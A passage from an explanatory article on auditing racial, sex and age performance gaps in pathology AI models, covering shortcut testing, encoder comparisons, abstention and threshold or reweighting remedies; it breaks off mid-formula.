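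The strictest set had 800 patients, and the researchers held back a fifth of them for validation. That fifth included about 32 Black and 12 Asian patients, so the 0.570 figure is very uncertain.

Chen and colleagues looked for the source of the signal in the attention weights, which tended to be higher in the epidermis, the outermost layer of skin. When they removed every epidermis tile from the validation slides, AUROC fell by about 0.05. When they kept only the epidermis, AUROC stayed about the same or rose for some groups, although most slides were less than a fifth epidermis. So the epidermis was enough for the prediction, but the rest of the tissue also held much of the signal.

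Pigment is the obvious possible explanation, since the epidermis contains the cells that make it. Sun exposure and the part of the body biopsied could also differ between groups, and both affect how the epidermis looks. Whichever explanation is right, we still wouldn't know whether a model for diagnosing melanoma would use the same signs.

### What diagnostic models encode

Vaidya's study gives direct evidence that models encode race. The Mount Sinai team report that the features learned by the models in Vaidya's study retained information about race in all three tasks. According to Chen and colleagues, the models with better diagnostic accuracy in that study also tended to predict race better. That could mean that information about race helps with diagnosis, but a better encoder may simply capture more information of every kind from the tissue.

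Evidence from other kinds of image is similar. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the frozen features of a chest X-ray model. The classifier identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while three radiologists did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers suggest that the demographic information in these features might explain why the model missed more disease in some groups. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that X-ray, eye and skin models all encode demographic attributes, and links this to their performance gaps.

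Encoding and the performance gap can be linked even if the model never relies on the patient trait it encodes. For example, if a disease looks very different in old and young patients, age will be easy to read from the images, and a model may also recognise the disease less accurately at some ages.

If reading race from tissue produced the gaps, they should tend to be largest where race is easiest to read. In pathology, the few available figures don't show this pattern. At Mount Sinai, AUROC for predicting race was 0.75 in breast, 0.63 in lung and 0.54 in brain tissue. Vaidya's gaps between White and Black patients followed the opposite order, with the smallest in breast subtyping and the largest in IDH1 prediction in glioma. This is very weak evidence, because it covers only three tasks in different patients, and the hospital signatures in TCGA may make race easier to read from its glioma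 slides than from Mount Sinai's brain slides. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that how easily models read race is a good guide to where gaps will occur.

### The Harvard group's three explanations

Yu's group found performance gaps between patient groups in about 29% of tasks and offers three explanations for them. Caruso describes these explanations without giving figures, so they are best treated as hypotheses for an auditor to test.

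A model trained on few patients from a group may do worse on them, even if it uses no demographic information, because it may have seen too few examples of how tumours look in that group. Unequal sample sizes can't be the whole explanation, because Yu's team sometimes found worse performance in a group that was about as well represented as the others.

The same pattern can arise in other ways. A group that is small in the training data is usually small in the test data too, which makes large gaps more likely by chance, and its patients may come from just one or two hospitals. To test whether the number of training patients is the cause, an auditor could keep the test set fixed and train the aggregator with 50, 100 and 200 patients from the smaller group, and then with the larger group cut down to the same size. If it is the cause, the gap should shrink as the two groups get closer in size.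 This doesn't test the encoder, because the auditor usually can't change its pretraining data.

**Different disease incidence.** Some cancers are more common in certain groups, and the models become better at diagnosing them there. Part of this is sample size again, since the model sees fewer examples of the cancer in the other groups. But a model that can read race could also learn how common each diagnosis is in each group, and adjust its scores accordingly:

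odds of adenocarcinoma = strength of the tissue evidence × odds of adenocarcinoma in the patient's group

In an invented example, 60% of lung tumours in group A and 40% in group B are adenocarcinomas, and the rest are squamous. The tissue features on one slide are 1.2 times as likely in adenocarcinoma as in squamous tumours. In group A the odds of adenocarcinoma are 1.2 × 60/40 = 1.8, which gives a score of 0.64. In group B they are 1.2 × 40/60 = 0.8, which gives a score of 0.44. With a shared threshold of 0.5, the model labels the same tissue adenocarcinoma in group A and squamous in group B.

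If this is what happens, group B should have lower sensitivity for adenocarcinoma but higher sensitivity for squamous cell carcinoma. Lower sensitivity for both would need another explanation. Finding the expected pattern wouldn't confirm this explanation, because a scanner that shifts all the scores in one direction produces the same pattern. A more direct test is to retrain the aggregator with the same mix of diagnoses in every group and see whether the gap shrinks.

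Results from EGFR prediction count against a simple version of the incidence explanation. Asian patients have EGFR mutations more often, yet the models in *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* were less accurate for them. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the models may have trained on too few Asian patients, and accuracy also depends on each group's mix of mutated and unmutated tumours.

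If a model recognises adenocarcinoma partly by the visible effects of a driver mutation (one that helps a tumour grow), it will do worse in groups where that mutation is rarer. *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* reports that an early model predicted six mutated genes, including EGFR and KRAS, from lung slides with AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.856. *Generative artificial intelligence in lung cancer care* notes that the frequency of several driver mutations differs between populations. Neither finding shows that a subtyping model relies on these mutations.

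An auditor with gene sequencing data can check by comparing groups separately among patients with and without the mutation. If the mutation is the only cause, there should be no gap in either comparison, and the overall gap in sensitivity should be:

gap = difference in mutation frequency × (sensitivity with the mutation − sensitivity without it)

Suppose 40% of adenocarcinomas in one group and 15% in another carry the mutation, and the model finds 96% of tumours with it and 84% of those without it. The gap in sensitivity between the groups is then 0.25 × 12 = 3 points. To produce the 7.9-point adenocarcinoma gap in Vaidya's study, the model would have to be about 32 points less sensitive to tumours without the mutation. The gap also can't exceed the difference in the mutation's frequency, so a 5-point difference can't explain an 8-point gap.

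Even if the figures fit, the model may not be detecting the mutation itself. For example, tumours with the mutation might form clearer glands, which would make them easier for anyone to recognise as adenocarcinoma.

Yu's stronger claim, that the models rely on demographic patterns, has some indirect support. His group found that the performance gaps shrank when it trained models to play down differences between demographic groups. This comes closer to testing whether models use demographic information than any measure of how well that information can be read from them, but such training can also change other things about a model.

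### Matching patients

The easiest test, which needs no retraining, is to pair each patient in one group with a patient in the other who has the same diagnosis, stage, specimen type and hospital, and then measure the gap again. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) used a related method, resampling the test set, to study race and sex gaps in X-ray models.

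If the gap disappears after matching, differences in case mix are the more likely cause, provided enough pairs remain to detect a gap of the original size. If it persists, the model may be using demographic signs, but the tumours could also differ in ways the auditor didn't match, such as grade. The audit should report the gap before and after matching, because patients still get the wrong diagnoses even when case mix explains the gap.

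### Shortcut testing

A stronger test changes how much a model encodes an attribute and checks whether the gap changes with it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed this method on chest X-rays and skin photographs, not tissue slides. For age, it works as follows:

1. Train a network to detect a disease, and attach a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same features.
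2. Vary the influence of the age output on training. A positive setting makes the features encode age more strongly, and a negative one pushes age information out of them. The researchers trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 settings.
3. Freeze each network's features and train a simple model to predict age from them. Its average error measures the encoding, with a small error meaning strong encoding.
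4. Measure how much each network's error rates change with age.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between encoding and the change in error rates, leaving out networks that have become too inaccurate to be useful. A clear correlation indicates a shortcut.

The team first tried the method on fluid around the lungs, varying the link between age and disease in the training data. When patients with fluid were 11 years older on average than those without, the correlation was strong (−0.67, negative because a larger error in predicting age means weaker encoding). When the ages were about equal, it was not significant (0.12). In the original data, where the age difference was three years, it was weak but significant (−0.22).

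Networks that encoded age equally well, with errors of about nine years, had very different age gaps. For patients with the same true diagnosis, the odds of a positive result changed by 47% per decade of age in networks trained on the first version, and by 1.6% in those trained on the second. An auditor therefore could not have identified the networks with a serious age gap by measuring how well age could be read from their features.

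The method also detected a race shortcut for enlarged hearts in the Stanford X-rays, where some networks with smaller gaps were just as accurate as the original. It found no clear sign of an age shortcut for acne. Acne patients were almost 19 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed more acne in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no consistent effect on the gap. The researchers suggest that acne might look different in older patients, or that their labels or images might be worse. A weak age shortcut remains possible, because the correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07), not far from the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut for fluid.

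Brown and colleagues warn that the test shows whether a shortcut exists, not how much of the gap it causes. It can also mislead if the settings barely change the encoding or the patient groups are small. In pathology, the encoder usually stays frozen, so the aggregator is the natural place to apply the method. Training 125 aggregators is feasible because the tile features need computing only once. It is harder to get a test set large enough to measure the gap reliably for every aggregator.

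Auditors can also erase the attribute from a frozen encoder's features and measure how much diagnostic performance falls. But signs of age and disease can overlap, so the erasure may remove both. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), a study of eye-image foundation models, therefore adds a comparison between patients of matched age. Age can't help predict disease among these patients, so a drop in performance suggests that the erased features also contained real signs of disease. Auditors should also check whether a more flexible network can still predict the attribute, because methods that erase only linear signals may leave others behind.

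### Removing tissue regions

An auditor who suspects that a particular tissue contributes to a performance gap can delete its tiles, rerun the trained diagnostic model and check whether the gap shrinks. The skin study used the same method on a model that predicted race. For a melanoma model, removing the epidermis would also remove signs of melanoma, so overall sensitivity would probably fall too. Deleting the same number of random tiles from each slide provides a useful comparison, because losing tiles can itself change a prediction.

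Attention maps can suggest which tissue to remove, but they can't replace the removal test. In *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026), which covers brain and spinal cord tissue, blood from the sampling procedure appeared in 27% of the five highest-weighted tiles per slide with Virchow2 and in 4% with UNI2-h. Such tiles were equally common in correctly and incorrectly classified cases, and the study concludes that blood alone does not drive the predictions. Deleting the blood tiles would have tested this more directly.

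### When using a demographic correlate may be legitimate

A model can use signs of age or sex without being flawed. Brown and colleagues point out that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, and that a model prevented from using such facts may perform worse. They reserve "shortcut" for an effect that widens the gap between groups without considerably improving performance.

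Under that definition, an auditor has to show a benefit in the patients the hospital treats, because a link between age and diagnosis in the training data may be weaker or absent in them. The patients most at risk are those who are unusual for their diagnosis, such as a man with breast cancer or a dark-skinned patient with melanoma. A model that relies on sex or skin colour will tend to miss these cases, so the auditor should report its sensitivity for them separately, however few they are.

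Race needs a stricter standard than age because age is a measured quantity with known effects on tissue and disease, whereas self-reported race is a social category. Brown and colleagues think any use of such an attribute is likely to be a shortcut. EGFR triage is a hard case because Asian patients have the mutation more often. A model that raised their scores for that reason would find more of their mutations at a shared threshold. But it would give White and Black patients lower scores for the same tissue evidence, and some of them would miss a gene test they needed.

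If age improves a diagnosis, it is better to give the model the patient's recorded age than to let it infer age from the tissue. The hospital can then remove that input and measure the effect. Doctors are also less likely to count age twice, by lowering their estimate of a young patient's chance of cancer without knowing that the model has already lowered its score for the same reason.

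## Whether a foundation model narrows the gap

Replacing the encoder with a foundation model is one of the simplest changes a hospital can make to a pathology model, and many will make it whatever its effect on the gaps, because foundation models are more accurate. In the most direct test in pathology, by Vaidya's team, foundation models narrowed the gaps between racial groups but did not close them. Much of the other evidence comes from X-rays and eye images, where newer encoders have narrowed some gaps, widened others and often made little difference.

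### Comparing two encoders fairly

To measure how a new encoder affects a gap, an auditor has to compare it with the old one using the same training and test patients, random splits and aggregator. The training settings can differ, because a learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts a network) that suits one encoder may not suit another. Zoellin, Merk and György (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology*, compared 34 encoders on 39 eye-image tasks and searched for the best learning rates for each encoder separately, using the same search procedure and dataset. Larger encoders appeared more sensitive to a badly chosen rate, so using one rate for all of them could put a large foundation model at a disadvantage.

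A fair comparison sets both models' thresholds by the same rule, because two encoders can produce scores on different scales. The same cut-off of 0.5 might give one model a false positive rate of 10% and the other 25%. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, set each model's threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% over all patients before comparing the groups.

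The test slides may also have been in an encoder's pretraining data, as nearly all of TCGA was for CTransPath. Lotfinia and colleagues compared their X-rays with the published list of pretraining images for the encoder RAD-DINO. Of their 125,992 test images, 114,625 were on the list, so they repeated part of the analysis without RAD-DINO and one other encoder with overlapping data. Where no list exists, an auditor can follow Zoellin and colleagues, who reran their comparison using only datasets available on request, which are unlikely to be in a collection gathered from the web. But many pathology encoders were trained on private hospital archives, so the auditor may have to ask the developer which hospitals and years the slides came from.

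Even a clean comparison may not show why a gap changed. UNI differs from ResNet-50 in its design, size, training method and training images, and any of these could explain the change. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* therefore includes a control with the same architecture as a pathology encoder but trained on everyday photographs. Anyone who claims that pathology pretraining itself narrows gaps needs this control, though a hospital can choose between two encoders without it.

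The auditor should then report each group's result as well as the gap. This invented example gives the sensitivity of three encoders in two groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Miss rate in B divided by miss rate in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old encoder | 90% | 74% | 16 points | 2.6 |
| New encoder | 93% | 85% | 8 points | 2.1 |
| Third encoder | 80% | 76% | 4 points | 1.2 |

The new encoder halves the gap and misses fewer cases in both groups, but it still misses 15% of cases in group B and 7% in group A. The third encoder has the smallest gap, mainly because it misses twice as many cases in group A as the old one did. An auditor who ranked the encoders by gap alone would choose the third, although the new one is better for both groups.

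A gap also tends to shrink when a model improves for everyone. If an encoder halved every miss rate, group A would go from 10% to 5% and group B from 26% to 13%. The gap would fall from 16 points to 8, but patients in group B would still be 2.6 times as likely as those in group A to have their cancer missed. The ratio is therefore worth reporting alongside the difference.

Better accuracy also shrinks the gap that chance produces. The sampling error of a sensitivity p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.40 at 80% and 0.22 at 95%. If one encoder has 80% sensitivity in every group and another has 95%, neither favours any group, but on the same test set the second will show a chance gap only a little over half as large.

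To test whether the gap has really changed, the auditor can use the fact that both encoders classified the same patients. Suppose group A has 400 true cases and group B has 100. In group B, the new encoder finds 15 cases that the old one missed and misses 4 that the old one found, a net gain of 11 points. In group A it gains 20 cases and loses 8, a net gain of 3 points. The gap therefore falls by 8 points. For each group,

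standard error of the change = √(g + l − (g − l)² / n) / n

where g is the number of cases gained, l the number lost and n the number of true cases. This gives 4.2 points for group B and 1.3 for group A, or 4.4 for the change in the gap. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from about −1 to 17 points, so even halving the gap falls just short of significance here. An auditor who treated the two encoders' results as separate samples would get a wider interval, from −4 to 20.

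With only 50 true cases in group B, the old gap would be significant and the new one would not. The change between them would be well short of significance, so these results would not prove that the new encoder closed the gap.

### The encoder comparison in Vaidya's study

Vaidya's team compared the encoders ResNet-50, CTransPath and UNI. The study's code repository, Mahmood Lab's *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models*, lists three aggregators to use with them: attention pooling, a variant of it called CLAM, and TransMIL, which also relates tiles to one another. That makes nine combinations. The team also tried the encoders on slides with standardised stain colours.

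According to the study's abstract, which is included in the repository, the published race gaps of 10.9% in lung subtyping and 16.0% in IDH1 prediction are differences in AUROC between White and Black patients, measured with what the team calls common modelling approaches. The abstract also confirms the lower of the two published figures for breast subtyping, 3.0%.

If these gaps are real, they are gaps in ranking, so better features could narrow them but changing the threshold could not. The lung gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Even if Black patients were the smallest group in both classes, with 100 adenocarcinomas and 26 squamous tumours, an AUROC of around 0.85 would have a margin of error of about ±7 points. The IDH1 gap is much less certain. With the smallest counts in that task, 15 gliomas with the mutation and 9 without, the margin around an AUROC of 0.8 would be about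 ±18 points.

The team also combined the weaker encoders with two standard methods for reducing bias. Importance weighting makes errors on patients from under-represented groups count more during training. Adversarial regularisation adds a second network trained to predict race from the model's features, and penalises the model when that network succeeds. According to Mass General Brigham, these methods reduced the gaps only marginally. Foundation models did better than the weaker encoders with either method, although gaps remained. The team could not try either method on IDH1 prediction, because the EBRAINS training data don't include race.

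This result is useful to hospitals because they can switch to a foundation model without knowing the race of the training patients. The abstract gives the direction of the change but not its size, so an auditor can't tell from it whether the lung gap fell from 10.9 points to 9 or to 3. Anyone can measure the size of the change for IDH1 prediction, because the slides are public and Mahmood Lab provides 20 ready-made splits, commands for all nine combinations and a script that reports AUROC and differences in sensitivity for White, Asian and Black patients.

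The comparison on breast and lung slides may favor UNI, because the test slides came from Mass General Brigham and UNI was trained mainly on slides from that group's two main hospitals in Boston. Even if none of the test slides were among its 100,000 pretraining slides, UNI had learned from slides that the same laboratories stained and scanned. The comparison on IDH1 prediction favors CTransPath instead, because the test slides came from TCGA, which CTransPath was trained on and UNI was not. A smaller gap between patient groups with UNI would therefore be more convincing on IDH1 prediction, if the task had more patients.

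### What abstaining does to the gap

The lung subtyping study by Zhang and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in June 2026, also reports foundation model results by patient group. The study tested whether TRUECAM, a package of three additions, improves a model. The first addition changes the model's final layers so that it becomes less confident about slides unlike its training data. The second discards tiles that look much the same in both lung cancer subtypes, such as inflamed or dead tissue. The third is conformal prediction, which lets the model abstain.

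Conformal prediction starts with a set of calibration patients, here 100, whose diagnosis is known. For each one, the software calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct subtype, so a high value means a bad prediction. It takes the 96th smallest of the 100 values as its limit, so that its answers for new patients include the correct subtype about 95% of the time. If the limit is 0.70, the software keeps every subtype with a probability of at least 0.30. A patient with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 therefore gets one subtype, while a patient with 0.60 and 0.40 gets both, which counts as "unsure", and a pathologist decides.

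Most of the patient-group figures are for Inception-v3, an older type of network that the team trained from scratch on TCGA. The table shows how much the additions reduced the gap between the best and worst groups. The rows on prediction-set size compare models that can abstain, with a target of 90% correct. The average set size shows how often a model is unsure. If every patient gets one or two answers, an average of 1.2 means the model abstained for 20% of them.

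| Gap in Inception-v3 | Reduction on TCGA | Reduction on CPTAC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by race, without abstaining | 38.1% | 78.3% |
| Average prediction-set size, by race | 42.2% | 27.4% |
| Average prediction-set size, by sex | 51.6% | 73.0% |

The accuracy gap between male and female patients narrowed where it had been fairly large and otherwise stayed about the same. Removing the same number of tiles at random didn't noticeably improve accuracy or narrow the gaps, so the benefit depends on which tiles the software discards.

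These are relative reductions, so 38.1% could mean a fall from 8 points to 5 or from 2 to 1.2. On TCGA, the additions raised accuracy from 84% to about 90%, which explains part of the fall because that increase alone would shrink a gap due to chance by about 18%. The TCGA comparison used 189 patients, according to the Zhang and colleagues preprint, and one of its racial groups consists of patients with no reported race. The CPTAC result is stronger because it includes more patients, but it pools hospitals, so differences between hospitals may have caused part of the original gap.

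The evidence is weaker for UNI and CONCH. The journal article reports that, with the additions, performance across groups was "fairer or comparable" in most cases. Both models were already much more accurate on TCGA than Inception-v3, at about 93% and 92%, which left less room for improvement. The additions reduced their errors by 10% and 8%.

The study can't show whether using UNI or CONCH as the encoder, instead of Inception-v3, narrows the gaps, because the models also differed in other ways. On CPTAC, the team tested an Inception-v3 model trained only on TCGA, but trained the UNI and CONCH models on CPTAC itself. The models also worked at different magnifications and combined tiles in different ways.

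Abstaining can make a gap look smaller than it is. With a target of 95%, Inception-v3 with all three additions abstained for about 15 of 89 test patients, and the number of wrong labels fell from 14 to fewer than 4. How those 15 patients were divided between the groups matters a great deal. Suppose the old encoder in the invented example may abstain, with 100 true cases in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
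|---|---|---|
| Missed without abstaining | 10 of 100 | 26 of 100 |
| Sent to a pathologist | 10 | 30 |
| Missed among the rest | 5 of 90 (6%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |

The gap falls from 16 points to 3, but the model now leaves three times as many patients in group B to a pathologist. That is the right outcome if pathologists have time to read those slides carefully, but otherwise group B waits longer for a diagnosis. An audit should therefore report each group's abstention rate and its error rate among the remaining patients.

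The 95% target doesn't guarantee 95% in each group either, because it is an average over all patients. A model could include the correct answer for 97% of patients in a group that makes up four fifths of the total and for 87% of the rest, and still reach 95% overall.

### Why pretraining might help, and why it might not

A small patient group usually has few labelled slides. A network trained from scratch has to learn from those slides both what tissue looks like and which signs indicate the disease. A foundation model has already learned the general appearance of tissue, including some rare patterns, from unlabelled slides, so the aggregator has less to learn and can need far fewer labelled slides. Glocker and colleagues describe a chest X-ray foundation model whose developers reached an AUROC of 0.95 for tuberculosis using only 45 labelled X-rays for the task.

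Pretraining can also make a model less sensitive to differences in staining, which helps patients at hospitals that supplied few training slides. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* covers seven encoders and 14 types of soft-tissue tumour. The foundation models were more accurate than conventional networks on slides from the same hospital and from elsewhere, but even the best lost 6 to 10% of their accuracy on slides stained at other hospitals. Adding a few of those slides to the classifier's training data recovered much of the loss. A hospital could try this before replacing the encoder again.

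A larger collection of slides doesn't help a small patient group much if the extra slides come from the same kinds of patients as before, which is a risk when one hospital system supplies most of them.

Foundation models also retain information that a diagnostic model could misuse, such as the hospital signatures found in PathoROB and the demographic signs reported in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*. Some newer foundation models include a pretrained aggregator and describe the whole slide, but they still retain hospital signatures. Grisi and colleagues tested four of these models on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres and could identify the centre almost perfectly with each model.

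How much a link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data affects a model depends on the encoder. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) reports an experiment in which this link ranged from none to complete in the training sets and was absent from the test sets. With an attention aggregator, the average robustness score was 85 for the encoder CONCH and 67 for the encoder Kaiko (higher is better). An audit result for one foundation model is therefore weak evidence about another.

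### Changing the patients in the pretraining data

The clearest way to test the effect of skewed pretraining data is to train two encoders that differ only in their data. Pathology lacks this experiment, but Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on photographs of the back of the eye in *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*. They used identical procedures to train one encoder on 904,170 images from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and another on the same number from a diabetes prevention programme in Shanghai. They then compared the two on London patients.

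The London patients were 69 years old on average and the Shanghai patients 47. The last column shows the difference in AUROC for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, when the encoders stayed frozen:

| Age | Share of London images | Share of Shanghai images | Which encoder did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1.5% | 27.9% | Shanghai, by 0.073 |
| 40 to 70 | 46.7% | 68.5% | About equal |
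| Over 70 | 51.8% | 3.6% | London, by 0.047 |

Each encoder did better in the age group it had seen more of. There was no such pattern for ethnicity. All the Shanghai patients were Chinese, yet the Shanghai encoder's AUROC for White patients was 0.111 higher than the London encoder's in one task, detecting swelling of the central retina. Differences between men and women didn't follow the pretraining data either.

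The two collections also differed in cameras and in how many patients were ill, so age may not explain everything. The team therefore trained a third encoder, replacing about 300,000 of the London photographs with synthetic ones that matched the ages of the young Shanghai patients. It detected retinopathy in young patients significantly better than the original London encoder did, and performed about as well overall on most tasks. This is better evidence that age itself matters, although synthetic images may differ from real ones in other ways.

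Zhou and colleagues suggest that age had an effect because it visibly changes the blood vessels in the retina, while ethnicity and sex change them much less. They say it is unknown whether the result extends to pathology. If their explanation is right, the effect depends on how strongly a characteristic changes the tissue's appearance, which could differ between a breast and a retina. Balancing the pretraining data by race may not be enough on its own. In chest X-rays, Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern of race gaps with and without it.

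### Foundation models in chest X-rays and eye images

Glocker and colleagues tested the X-ray foundation model that needed only 45 images for tuberculosis. They trained classifiers on its features and compared them with DenseNet-121, an older network trained on the same Stanford X-rays. The classifiers built on the foundation model were less accurate overall and had larger race and sex gaps. Their performance at detecting fluid around the lungs (sensitivity minus false positive rate) was about 11% lower for Black patients than the average over all groups.

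Glocker's comparison differs somewhat from the choice a pathology hospital faces. The team could not adjust the foundation model, because its developers offered only its features, whereas training had adapted every layer of the older network to X-rays. In pathology, the older encoder usually stays frozen too. When both encoders are general-purpose, their gaps can be similar. *Foundation Models Fail to Close* (2025) reports that two medical X-ray encoders had gaps similar to, or sometimes smaller than, those of an encoder trained on everyday photographs. In eye images, Zoellin and colleagues found similar age and sex gaps with all their encoders. Virchow, the pathology model, was the most accurate of the 34 overall, but its gaps were much like the others'.

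Yang and colleagues compared an X-ray foundation model, CheXzero, with three radiologists on 666 X-rays. On the three findings they highlight, the model roughly matched or beat the radiologists overall, but how often it missed disease varied more between patient groups. This comparison carries over poorly to pathology. CheXzero learned from X-rays and their reports, and diagnoses by comparing an image with a phrase such as "The patient has pneumonia", whereas most pathology models use an aggregator trained on labelled slides. To repeat the test, an auditor would need several pathologists to read the same slides without seeing the model's answers.

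Yang's team also compared the foundation model CheXzero with an older network trained on labelled X-rays. Their overall AUROCs for identifying X-rays with no finding were nearly the same (0.85 for CheXzero and 0.84 for the older network). CheXzero had smaller gaps across all the attributes and tasks compared when tested on new X-rays from the Boston hospital that had supplied its training images, but the older network generally had smaller gaps on X-rays from four other collections.

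The same could happen with UNI, whose breast and lung results in Vaidya's study come from the hospital group that supplied most of its pretraining slides. A hospital elsewhere shouldn't assume its own gaps will narrow, and should run the comparison on its own patients before switching.

The aggregator can also affect the gap. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) kept RAD-DINO frozen and trained three kinds of classifier on its features: a single layer, a small network, and an attention module that draws on several layers of the encoder. The attention module was the most accurate for all eight labels, with an AUROC of 0.86 for pneumonia, compared with 0.79 for the single layer. The gap between racial groups narrowed for some findings, such as lung lesions, but was consistently larger for pneumonia.

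Race was also easiest to predict from the features with attention pooling, but easier prediction was not associated with larger gaps. Among the choices of layers, race was hardest to predict from the encoder's early layers alone, yet some of the largest gaps appeared with that choice.

Like a pathology pipeline, the set-up had a frozen encoder and a trained attention module, but the module combined parts of one X-ray instead of thousands of tiles. It also had 38 million parameters, many more than a typical pathology aggregator. The study used one hospital's data and measured only AUROC, which doesn't show what happens at a shared threshold. Its result is still a good reason to repeat an encoder comparison with a second aggregator. If a hospital finds that UNI narrows the gap with attention pooling but not with TransMIL, it has found a good combination but can't expect the same benefit from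 UNI in its next model.

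## Reducing the gap that remains

In Vaidya's study, switching to a foundation model narrowed the gaps more than applying standard bias corrections to weaker encoders, but it did not close them. A hospital that still finds a gap after the switch can move a threshold, change the training data or the weight each patient gets, retrain the aggregator with a different objective, or adapt the encoder. Moving a threshold requires no training, so it makes sense to start there.

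### Separate thresholds for patient groups

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers and hospitals examine the threshold for each patient group before retraining a model, although they did not test this. Adjusting thresholds suits a threshold gap, where one group's scores are all shifted upward relative to another's. In the earlier invented example, raising group B's threshold from 1 to 1.5 gave it the same sensitivity and false positive rate as group A.

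A ranking gap, such as the AUROC gaps that Vaidya's team published, is harder to close. Lowering the threshold for group C raised its sensitivity from 69% to 84%, but also raised its false positive rate from 16% to 31%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the task. Suppose the model selects glioma patients for an IDH1 gene test, and 80 of every 100 patients in group C carry the mutation. Among those 100 patients, the lower threshold would find 12 more mutations and lead to 3 more negative tests, which most hospitals would accept. In lung subtyping, where either error can lead to the wrong drug, lowering the threshold would mostly replace one kind of harm with another.

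Setting a separate threshold for each group also requires enough true cases in each group. If a hospital sets a threshold to catch 90% of cases using a group with 40 true cases, the sensitivity in future patients will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points with 400 true cases. Using 40 cases to correct a 5-point gap could easily leave another gap of the same size.

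The main objection to separate thresholds is that two patients with the same score could get different results because of the race in their records. The strength of this objection depends on whether the same score means the same risk in both groups. In the earlier example, a score of 1 meant a 50% chance of disease in group A but 27% in group B, so a shared threshold of 1 called patients in group B positive at a much lower risk. Group B reaches a 50% risk at a score of 1.5, so thresholds of 1 for group A and 1.5 for group B treat equal risk equally. If the scores are already well calibrated in both groups, separate thresholds treat equal risk differently. One patient with a 25% chance of a mutation could get a gene test while another with the same chance would not. The auditor should therefore compare the risk at the threshold in each group before changing anything.

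Even when the risks differ, race is an awkward basis for a threshold. Many patients have no recorded race, and someone would have to decide which threshold applies to them and to patients whose parents belong to different groups. Often the threshold can depend on a technical cause of the gap instead. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study in which Lotter narrowed a racial gap in missed disease by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken with the beam entering from the front and from the back.

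The equivalent in pathology would be a threshold for each scanner or laboratory. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* offers some support for this. It cites a controlled comparison of identical slides on different scanners, in which the scanner changed the calibration of the scores even when AUROC stayed largely stable. In the invented example of two hospitals, sensitivity was 95% at one and 75% at the other, which produced a racial gap of 12 points. Lowering the second hospital's threshold until its sensitivity also reached 95% would remove the gap without using anyone's race, and would help the White patients there too. The hospital would still need to check how many false positives this adds.

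### More patients, or more weight for the patients there are

More training slides from an underserved group should help if the model was trained on too few of that group's tumours. The earlier sample-size test, with 50, 100 and 200 of the group's patients, also shows whether to collect more. If sensitivity is still rising at 200, more patients are probably worthwhile. If it has levelled off, the gap likely has another cause, as some of the gaps in the Harvard audit seem to.

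The new patients should come from several hospitals, including some that also supply patients from the larger group. Otherwise the model may just learn another hospital's staining style. Some of the new patients also have to be kept out of training and used for testing, because an audit with only 20 test patients from the group could not show whether the extra training patients had helped.

Reweighting is the substitute when no new patients are available. Each patient's error counts in proportion to a weight:

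weight for group g = N / (K × n_g)

Here N is the number of training patients, K is the number of groups, and n_g is the number of patients in group g. With 400 patients in one group and 40 in the other, the weights are 0.55 and 5.5, so each patient in the smaller group counts ten times as much. Reweighting gives the groups equal influence but adds no information about the smaller one. By a standard approximation, an average over these 440 weighted patients is only as precise as one over about 145 equally weighted patients. A network can also memorise the 40 heavily weighted patients instead of learning what their tumours have in common.

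Mass General Brigham reported a marginal benefit from reweighting in Vaidya's study, but that result came from older encoders, so it doesn't show what reweighting would add to UNI.

A gentler form of reweighting fits the case where a model has learned that a diagnosis is more common in one group. It leaves the group sizes alone and gives every group the same mix of diagnoses:

weight for group g and class c = n_g × n_c / (N × n_gc)

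n_c is the number of patients with diagnosis c, and n_gc is the number in group g with that diagnosis. Suppose 240 of 400 patients in group A and 40 of 100 in group B have adenocarcinoma, and the rest have squamous tumours. The weights run from 0.73 for squamous patients in group B to 1.4 for adenocarcinoma patients in group B. After weighting, 56% of each group has adenocarcinoma, so race no longer helps to predict the diagnosis. These weights are mild enough to cost little precision.

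### FAIR-Path

Lin, Yu and colleagues published FAIR-Path with their 20-cancer audit in December 2025. It adds a training step based on contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar features to some pairs of examples and different features to others. According to Caruso, this step teaches the model to emphasise differences between cancer types and play down differences between demographic groups.

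Caruso does not give FAIR-Path's formula. The general supervised contrastive loss, on which methods of this kind build, works like this:

1. The network turns each patient's slides into a list of numbers z, scaled to a length of 1. Multiplying two patients' lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives their similarity, from −1 to 1.
2. For each patient i in a training batch, the software finds P(i), the other patients in the batch with the same cancer class, whatever their race, sex or age.
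3. It calculates the loss:

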